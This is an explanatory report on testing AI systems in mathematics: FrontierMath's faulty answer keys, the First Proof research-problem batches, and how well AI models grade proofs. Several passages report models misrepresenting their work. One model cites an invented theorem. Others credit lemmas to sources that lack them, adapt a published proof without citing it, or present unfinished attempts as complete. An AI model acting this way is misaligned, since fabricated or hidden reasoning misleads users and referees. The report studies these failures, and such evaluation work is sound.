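| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

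The first two rows come from Epoch AI's report on GPT-5.4, which found neither difference statistically significant. The third comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. This is decent evidence against memorisation, although the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, and all three comparisons used the old answer keys.

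Stronger evidence comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which has no access to the private problems. Its Claude Fable 5 took first place on the corrected benchmark in June 2026, which shows that a model does not need the answers to score close to 90%.

### The 2026 audit

Epoch AI knew from the start that some problems were faulty. In 2024 it had experts review a random sample a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, mentions known errors in 2% of problems and, to be safe, allows for errors in 10%.

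In January 2026, Epoch AI made small corrections to the grading of one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another. It also found a wording mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written.

According to henry, OpenAI then noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began a full audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians checked them one by one. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that the AI-assisted stage had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

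On 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". One missing condition can change a ten-digit answer, and exact matching gives no credit for coming close.

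The 2024 estimate of 5% was too low by a factor of about eight, even though it came from expert reviews of a random sample. The most likely reason is that reviewers who read a worked solution tend to follow its reasoning, including any mistakes. A strong model can solve the problem from scratch and produce a second answer to compare with the key, but until recently no model could do this for most of FrontierMath.

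The models' answers may have influenced the experts, as in the repair of Humanity's Last Exam, which would favour systems that reason like GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Epoch AI reports that the ranking of models barely changed, which is mildly reassuring. In October 2026 it began to audit other organisations' benchmarks too (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### How much wrong keys lower a score

Suppose a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, and no system ever matches a wrong key. A system that solves a share *p* of the sound problems then scores

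(1 − *e*)*p*

For Tier 4 of version 1, *e* was 19 out of 50, or 0.38. Even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%.

GPT-5 Pro's scores can test the formula, because Epoch AI ran the model on both versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists the model's old score as 13% (6 of 48 problems). LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 19.5% on version 2 (8 of 41). With *p* = 19.5%, the formula predicts an old score of 0.62 × 19.5%, or 12%.

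The prediction was very close, but luck probably helped. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two attempts at the old Tier 4, though not the same six. The 95% interval for 6 out of 48 is about 6% to 25%, so a much worse prediction would also have fallen within it.

GPT-5.5 fits less well. Digital Applied gathered figures from secondary sources that put it at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, where the formula predicts an old score of 45%. Chance alone could explain a gap of that size on so few problems, but the formula also simplifies in several ways:

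- Models sometimes match a wrong key, which raises the old score above the prediction.
- The formula treats the repaired problems as being as hard as the others. If they are easier, the new score overstates *p* and the prediction comes out too high, as it did for GPT-5.5.
- The value of 0.38 counts all 50 problems, but the scores leave out the two public ones.
- The two runs may have used different settings or budgets.

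GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 87% on the repaired ones a few months later. A rough correction is to divide the old score by 0.57, the share of problems in those tiers that were sound, which also gives about 87%. All of the apparent progress between the two models could therefore have come from the repairs. On Tier 4, the same correction raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to about 61%, compared with 88% for Fable 5. By this estimate, a little under half of the 50-point rise came from the repairs and the rest from a better model.

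The errors also distorted Epoch AI's own forecasts. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for then-current models. But 42% of the problems were faulty, so at most about 58% could be solved correctly. Either models had solved nearly all of the valid problems, or a fair number of their answers had matched wrong answers in the key.

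### Is FrontierMath saturated?

The top scores on Tier 4, the part of the benchmark that stayed difficult for AI the longest, rose as follows. The first four scores are based on the old answer keys.

| Model | Version | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | 1 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 | 88% |
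| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 2 | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 | 2 | 100% |

Tier 4 is saturated for the best models. Astra missed one of the 41 problems and Sol missed none, a difference too small to rank them by. Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. As henry notes, Epoch AI once suggested on its page of sample problems that some might resist AI for decades, but the last one was solved after 14 months.

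A perfect score is also evidence that the answer keys are correct. By the same formula, a single wrong key would have limited Sol to about 98%, unless Sol made the same mistake.

Tier 4 still separates weaker models. LLM Reference lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 39% and Mistral Large 4 at 27%. Gemini's lead over the other two is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between Kimi and Mistral.

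Mathematicians already knew the answer to every problem in Tiers 1 to 4. Epoch AI has since begun testing AI on unsolved problems. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which requires formal proofs.

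## First Proof: unpublished research problems graded by referees

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. A system must write a complete proof, which experts in the field review as they would for a journal. It therefore can't succeed with an unproved assumption or a lucky numerical search, as it can on FrontierMath.

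Eleven mathematicians began First Proof in February 2026, and the project ran three batches of ten problems that year. The best system passed 6 of 10 in June and solved 9 of 10 in October. The problems, the systems and the grading all changed between June and October, so the rise is a poor measure of how much AI improved.

### February: an open experiment

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas, intermediate results that go into a larger paper. Anyone could try them with any AI system. The organisers had no funding or marking scheme, and they said the list was not a benchmark, partly because ten questions were too few.

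*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by the person who wrote the tenth question, reports that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini solved 2 of the 10 questions in the organisers' own tests. AI companies also tried the questions with unreleased systems. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that these did far better than the companies' public models.

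Nobody could establish how much better the results were. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. The only forum for judging them was a message board, where no one was responsible for reading a long and possibly wrong proof to the end.

It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) states that its models generated and typeset every attempt it presented. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* adds that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, and says that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. An expert who picks out the one correct proof from a model's five attempts has helped by rejecting the wrong ones, even if the model wrote all five.

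There was also a small risk of contamination, because the organisers had tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. They had switched off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

### How the June test worked

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues took over the testing and the marking.

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with a proof of at most 8 pages that had never been public. They agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems outside the organisers' controlled tests, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. They also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it went and how hard it had been to find.
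2. In late April the authors tried their problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. This time they used zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store the conversation. The models solved none of the ten problems that ended up in the test.
3. An expert refereed each human solution. The organisers then chose ten problems to balance fields, locations and difficulty, from a pool that Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts at around 20.
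4. Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four AI systems, each on a fresh cloud computer. A system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return ten proofs of up to 12 pages each.
5. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three of the 30 referees then read each solution.
6. Each referee recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An editorial board read the reports and settled on a single verdict. The top two count as a pass.

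The line between minor and major revisions determines whether a proof passes, and some referees asked where it lay. The organisers told them to call an error minor if they would trust a correction by a mathematician from the field without reading it. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof had to be graded minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

The referees often differed over the exact verdict, but they rarely disagreed about whether a solution passed under this rule. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery (2026)* tabulates their recommendations and shows a split between pass and fail on only one of 39 solutions. Two referees wanted minor revisions to that solution and one wanted major revisions, and the board passed it.

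### June's results

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | no added harness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

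Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The UCLA harness passed the same five as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed. Timeouts corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, so its score probably understates what it can do.

Published counts for ProofCouncil vary. Castelvecchi (2026), in the *Nature* news story *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives 6 out of 10, which matches the board's verdicts. Howlett gives "six or seven" and says the count is uncertain because some answers were on the border of a pass. A First Proof press release (2026) says that ProofCouncil's 9 in October was two more than in June, which implies 7 in June.

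The seventh is most likely Problem 6. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a flawless verdict on that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received one too. This is a sensible guess about what the system could do, but ProofCouncil's actual score was 6.

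One of the six passes was for a partial answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, proved it for another family of values that seems to be new, and found counterexamples for nearly every *p* above 1/3. The problem's authors had not settled every case either, and their main result covers values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

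The test had no expert baseline, although the headline of the *Nature* story compares AI with humans. The test included only problems that their authors had already solved, so the human score was automatically 10 out of 10. The authors also worked in their own fields and took from a few hours to several months, while each system had a day to cover ten fields.

### A Möbius band made of triangles

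If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. A conjecture from 1977 held that a strip 1 unit wide must be more than √3 units long, about 1.73, to form a Möbius band without passing through itself. Richard Schwartz of Brown University worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

For First Proof, Schwartz changed the band to one made of triangles with all their corners on the edges of the strip, so each triangle has one side along an edge and two sides running across. When the band is placed in space, each triangle stays flat, but its side along the edge gets shorter and its other two sides get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit, meaning that no shorter band works, but bands as close to √3 as you like do.

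Schwartz's advance statement outlines the proof. The first half, which shows that the length *β* cannot be below √3, goes like this:

1. A topological argument shows that two straight segments across the strip end up in one plane in space, at right angles and without crossing, roughly like the bar and stem of a T. Call the bar *A* and the stem *B*. Neither is shorter in space than it was on the strip, so *B* has length at least 1.
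2. Let *s* be the sideways distance between the two ends of *A*, so that *A* has length √(1 + *s*²) on the strip. Cutting the band along *A* leaves a trapezoid with parallel sides of length *β* + *s* and *β* − *s*. In space, each of these sides becomes a path from one end of *A* to the other, and the path is no longer than the side was.
3. One path passes through the far end of *B*, which is at least 1 away from the line through *A*. By Pythagoras, a detour that far out has length at least √(5 + *s*²). The other path is at least as long as *A*.
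4. Suppose the detour is on the side of length *β* + *s*. (If it is on the other side, *s* changes sign.) Then *β* is at least √(5 + *s*²) − *s* and also at least √(1 + *s*²) + *s*. As *s* grows, the first bound falls and the second rises. They meet at *s* = 1/√3, where both equal √3, so *β* can never be less than that.

The geometry in steps 2 to 4 is elementary. The hard part is thinking to look for the T and proving that it exists, and Schwartz had already published that idea for paper bands. Schwartz therefore expected a good graduate student who knew that paper to solve the new problem fairly quickly, and someone who didn't know it to need perhaps years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the published one.

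Three of the four systems passed, and all three adapted Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, even using the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called this "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background to the second half of its proof, although the first half was the part that relied on it.

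Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted ProofCouncil's version would probably be rejected immediately. Under their rule it got minor revisions, because the mathematics was right. The pass is good evidence that these systems can recognise a relevant proof and carry it over to a new setting, which is useful in research, but it is little evidence that they could have found the T themselves. ProofCouncil did contribute something of its own in the second half, a band of six triangles that surprised the referees.

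### A theorem that did not exist

Larry Guth of MIT set a problem about four-dimensional boxes. Suppose a map bends and stretches a box *R* so that it covers another box *S* once, boundary to boundary. The map can lengthen curves but can't increase the area of any surface. It then can't increase volume either, so *R* must have at least as much volume as *S*.

Guth's proposition is stronger. Write the sides of *S* in increasing order as *S*₁ to *S*₄, and suppose that the shortest side of *R* is much shorter than *S*₁. Then, up to a fixed constant, either the product of the two longest sides of *R* is at least *S*₃*S*₄, or the volume of *R* is at least

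*S*₁ *S*₂^(1/2) *S*₃^(3/2) *S*₄

This is the volume of *S* multiplied by √(*S*₃/*S*₂). For example, if *S*₃ is 100 times *S*₂, *R* needs about ten times the volume of *S*, again up to the constant.

All four systems failed, in quite different ways. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such result. The model then deduced the answer from this theorem in a few lines. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the reference would have seen a short, tidy proof.

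The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus began with two inequalities that cannot be right, because enlarging both boxes by a factor *c* multiplies one side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵.

ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951 and made real progress beyond the existing literature. It was clearly marked as unfinished, and ended by reducing the problem to a complicated inequality, with no reason given to believe it. This is probably one of the cases Howlett describes, in which a system ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still got the wrong answer. The verdict was "reject", the same as for the invented theorem, although an open admission of failure is far less dangerous to a user than a false proof.

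### A new route to a known result

Problem 5 concerns a heat equation for the temperature along a rod whose ends stay at zero, with random noise at every point and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The question is whether the rod can have more than one long-run pattern of fluctuation. The usual methods for proving uniqueness fail because the push is so abrupt. The three authors needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialities to prove that there is at most one pattern, using the long-run behaviour of solutions.

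ProofCouncil instead used a recent tool called the stochastic sewing lemma, which estimates the total effect of a very irregular force by adding up its effects over short intervals. This showed that the push is a small enough disturbance to compare the equation with the much simpler one without it. After any positive time, an event that has zero probability in the simple equation's steady state also has zero probability under the full equation. Uniqueness then follows by a classical argument. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the authors' own, since it holds at every fixed time. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

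ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its answer as a complete proof. The answer cited a theorem as if it held for every starting temperature, but the theorem holds only for almost every one, and the exceptions are the difficult cases. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. Running the harness on this problem cost $313, and running the model alone cost $11.

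### Which problems were hard, and where proofs went wrong

The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, took its two authors a serious effort over four to five months, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it flawlessly for $11. No system passed Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, though its author thought a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student could solve it in two or three weeks.

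Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Schwartz's problem fits that explanation, since a close model for its proof was in print. Problem 10 does not fit well, because every system failed on it even though its proof adapts a published argument about groups. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team suggests that some failures came from a missing idea and others from details the systems could not work out, which fits Problem 10 better.

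In all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures, the model cited a source instead of proving the hardest step. Besides the invented theorem and the misapplied one, it credited two key lemmas in Problem 3 to sources that don't contain them. In Problem 8 it cited well-known works irrelevant to the claim, and in Problem 10 it cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. Abouzaid and colleagues report more generally that the systems prove routine steps in meticulous detail and pass over the difficult ones. Anyone who uses such a proof would do well to check its references first.

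Missing citations make it hard to tell which parts of a proof are new. In February, both models that solved the tenth question used a published technique that was not in the author's solution, and neither cited a source. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the author describes suspecting a borrowed result only because the two solutions were so alike, then having to find it by hand.

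### October: separate scores and penalties

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours and without human input, and thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to mark the results. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that the referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly a proof is written) and attribution (whether it credits the work it uses). A proof could therefore lose marks for poor attribution without losing any for correctness.

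Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct from 0.5 upwards. A withheld answer scored zero.

| System | Models used | Web search | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | on | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | no added harness | on | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | on | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | off | 3 |
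| Humanize | Kimi K3 | off | 0 |

The negative marks are meant to discourage wrong proofs. If a right proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof had a better than even chance of being right. Siege withheld the most answers, five, and got three of the other five right.

The headline count doesn't reflect this restraint. A second system that also solved three problems but submitted wrong proofs for the other seven would get the same 3 out of 10. With full marks for each solved problem and a full penalty for each wrong proof, Siege would total 3 − 2 = 1 and the other system 3 − 7 = −4. A mathematician would much prefer Siege because it leaves fewer wrong proofs to read.

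ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost about $930 each. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. For now, checking a proof probably costs more than generating one. GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per correct proof, while the refereeing in June took up to a day and a half of expert time per solution. This is one reason for FirstProofGradingBench, which tests whether AI models can grade the solutions.

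Citations improved but were still often inadequate. Referees judged them adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was weak throughout, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for it.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Its submissions cost about $2,000, and all of them had major errors. Reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks.

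The gap is probably real, but one entrant isn't enough to tell how large it is. A harness can make a model perform worse. MerLean could use GPT-6 Astra, yet it solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. Humanize also ran without web search, which the three top systems had. The organisers plan to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, partly to learn how the open-weight ones fail.

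### Why the batches cannot be pooled

The batches are not comparable enough to add together, although twenty or thirty problems would give a much narrower margin of error than ten. The February batch has no official scores. In June, a solution passed if it received either of two verdicts from an editorial board, while in October it needed an average score of at least 0.5. The October rules also gave systems a reason to leave problems blank, which earlier rules had not. Each batch used new problems, and the limit on the length of the human proof rose from about 5 pages to 8 and then 12.

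The systems also changed. ProofCouncil ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June and on GPT-6 Astra models in October, so its two scores come from different systems. Its rise from 6 to 9 could reflect better models, a better harness or easier problems. It could also be luck, since a three-problem gap on a ten-problem test is weak evidence of a real difference.

The solutions to June's problems have been public since 10 June, which undermines the natural remedy of giving those problems to October's systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports full solutions to nine of June's problems, including Guth's, from a September run of its harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and no web access. This rerun settles little because the answers had been online for three months, the harness had extra time on two problems, an operator intervened on Guth's, and AI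 models rather than referees checked the solutions.

An unpublished problem works as a clean test only once, and the supply is small. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year. In February they thought ten questions were too few for a benchmark, but the organisers call the later batches benchmarks, and those have ten questions each.

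Even so, performance has fairly clearly improved. In October, every problem was solved by at least one system, compared with seven problems in June, and OpenAI's entry solved more problems than its predecessor for less than a third of the cost.

### What First Proof leaves out, and who pays for it

First Proof tests only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and set up the concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing either. The problems are also small by the standards of research, because the human proof has to be short. But they are much closer to a mathematician's daily work than exam questions are, because each one came up in somebody's own project.

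The test also covers only publicly available systems. This excluded Google's Aletheia, which specialises in mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so June's results understate what the companies could do at the time. But the rule also let the organisers publish the proofs, referees' reports, costs and logs, including every failure, whereas a company that announces a solution to an open problem need not disclose how many attempts failed.

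The February experiment had no funding. For June, the organisers asked the companies whose systems they were considering for donations with no conditions on their use, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave them. The money went towards creating problems and assessing solutions, including a modest research payment to each referee. None of it went to the editorial board or the directors of the foundation that runs the project. Charitable foundations paid for testing the academic systems. The funders for October also included Google.org and DARPA, the US defence research agency.

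This arrangement is safer than FrontierMath's, where OpenAI owned most of the problems and a contract kept the partnership secret. First Proof named its donors in the same report as the results, and its referees did not know whose solution they were reading. The organisers do know whose solution is whose, and they set the rules and choose which systems to admit, so a donor's influence would most likely show in their decisions. Both donors had systems in the October test, where OpenAI's model came second and Anthropic's Siege came fourth.

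## Whether AI models can grade mathematical proofs

Tests like First Proof are small largely because expert referees are scarce. Journals usually take half a year or more to review a proof, and Lauren Williams told Howlett that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". If AI models could grade proofs reliably, a test could include hundreds of proof problems instead of ten.

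Model graders now come close to human markers on olympiad problems when they have a good marking scheme. They still miss about a third of the errors that referees find in research proofs.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

*MathArena* (2025), the first paper on the testing platform of the same name, reports that in spring 2025 the best models often outperformed the top 1% of human participants in mathematics contests. Most of those contests asked only for a final answer, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for full proofs.

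*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each problem. Four people with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection rounds graded the proofs out of seven, with two graders for each problem. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks.

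Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as solutions. They often labeled a crucial step trivial, or generalized from a few small cases without proof, and a model loses no points for either when only the final answer is graded.

Models have improved a lot since then. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, GMA Network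 reports.

People graded the official AI entries at the IMO. Google DeepMind (2025) was among the first companies whose solutions the IMO's coordinators graded by the same criteria as students' work. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes a similar process for 2026, in which companies received the problems only after the students had finished. It also relays a LinkedIn post by the investor Deedy Das, who reported that four other models each scored 42 points in private tests, which are weaker evidence than official marks.

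### Building a grader and testing it

A basic model grader takes a problem and a solution and returns a whole number from 0 to 7. Its designer can also give it a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Researchers test the grader by running it on solutions that experts have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench to test how well AI models grade proofs. It has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions, one per problem from each of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini wrote a marking scheme for each problem based on the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Five experts then marked the solutions and could give credit for valid methods that a scheme didn't mention.

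One USAMO problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every real factor of *P* of a certain smaller degree *k* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a root that is not a real number. The marking scheme follows a proof that assumes all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction:

- 1 point for showing that it is enough to consider *n* = *k* + 1.
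- 2 points for removing one root at a time. This gives *n* polynomials, each with a zero among its *n* − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them must have a zero in the same position.
- 2 points for deducing that the polynomial without either of those two roots has two zero coefficients in a row.
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

A solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points. One that never uses the fact that the two roots differ loses a point for a minor gap.

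The extra material made a large difference. In the table, a positive bias means that the grader was too generous on average.

| Grader | Material beyond the problem and solution | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 3.00 | 31.9% | +2.61 |
| o3 | none | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| o3 | reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| o3 | marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
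| o3 | both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| ProofGrader (median of five o3 runs) | both | 0.93 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

When two or more experts marked the same solution, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader agreed this closely with the experts about ten percentage points less often. It also had the advantage of using the experts' own marking scheme, and o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues used a different one.

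A grader with an average bias near zero can still favor one model over another. When given both kinds of material, a single o3 run marked o3's own proofs 0.37 points too low and Gemini's 0.31 points too high. The difference of 0.68 points out of 7, or almost 10 percentage points, is enough to reverse a close ranking.

### Different graders, different rankings

The choice of grader matters even for final answers, which are much easier to check than proofs. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and had two models grade the same answers to 4,181 of them. The graders were Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's makers had trained for the job, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

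| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (3rd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (1st) | 86.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (2nd) | 84.5% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% (4th) | 83.0% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (5th) | 79.3% (5th) |

The gap between the graders was widest on hard problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter.

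The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In the cases where the question and answer key were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Most of its errors came from failing to recognize that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 as the height of a cone because the key had 1/2 + √93/6. The audit can't reveal mistakes that both graders made, but it leaves little doubt that Omni-Judge was the less accurate of the two.

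Using a better grader doesn't correct errors in the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*², and the key lists only four pairs. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs, which includes 9 and 2 because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. The grader, GPT-5 mini, marked the answer wrong because it followed its instructions to treat the key as correct.

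Dekoninck and colleagues used a jury of three models to grade proofs for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof in a standard format, and then each juror graded it using a marking scheme that people had heavily revised. Jurors whose marks differed by more than two points read one another's reports and tried to reconcile their marks. The final mark was the lowest of the three, because model graders tend to be generous.

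| Who marked | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

The jury's marks and GPT-5.4's were both almost identical to the reviewed marks. The review process itself produced some of this agreement, because the reviewers read the jurors' explanations and, for the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every flaw.

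Gemini gave Claude's proofs 19 points too many and its own 11 too many, which general leniency explains better than favouritism. Petrov and colleagues did find favouritism in o4-mini, the most accurate of their three model graders. It gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than it should have relative to other companies' models.

### Fluent proofs that skip the hard step

A grader's most dangerous mistake is to accept a well-written argument with a gap in it. Petrov and colleagues report that AI graders in 2025 often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. Human markers gave o3-mini's USAMO solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave the same solutions 19.5.

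ProofGrader still makes this mistake, though less often. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions on which its marks differed greatly from the experts'. It gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. It was too harsh about as often as it was too lenient, for instance when it deducted marks twice for one flaw.

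A model can be good at solving problems and still be bad at spotting such holes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs. This is likely because a grader tends to follow the argument it is given, as the reviewers of FrontierMath's answer keys probably did.

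### Testing graders on First Proof's referee reports

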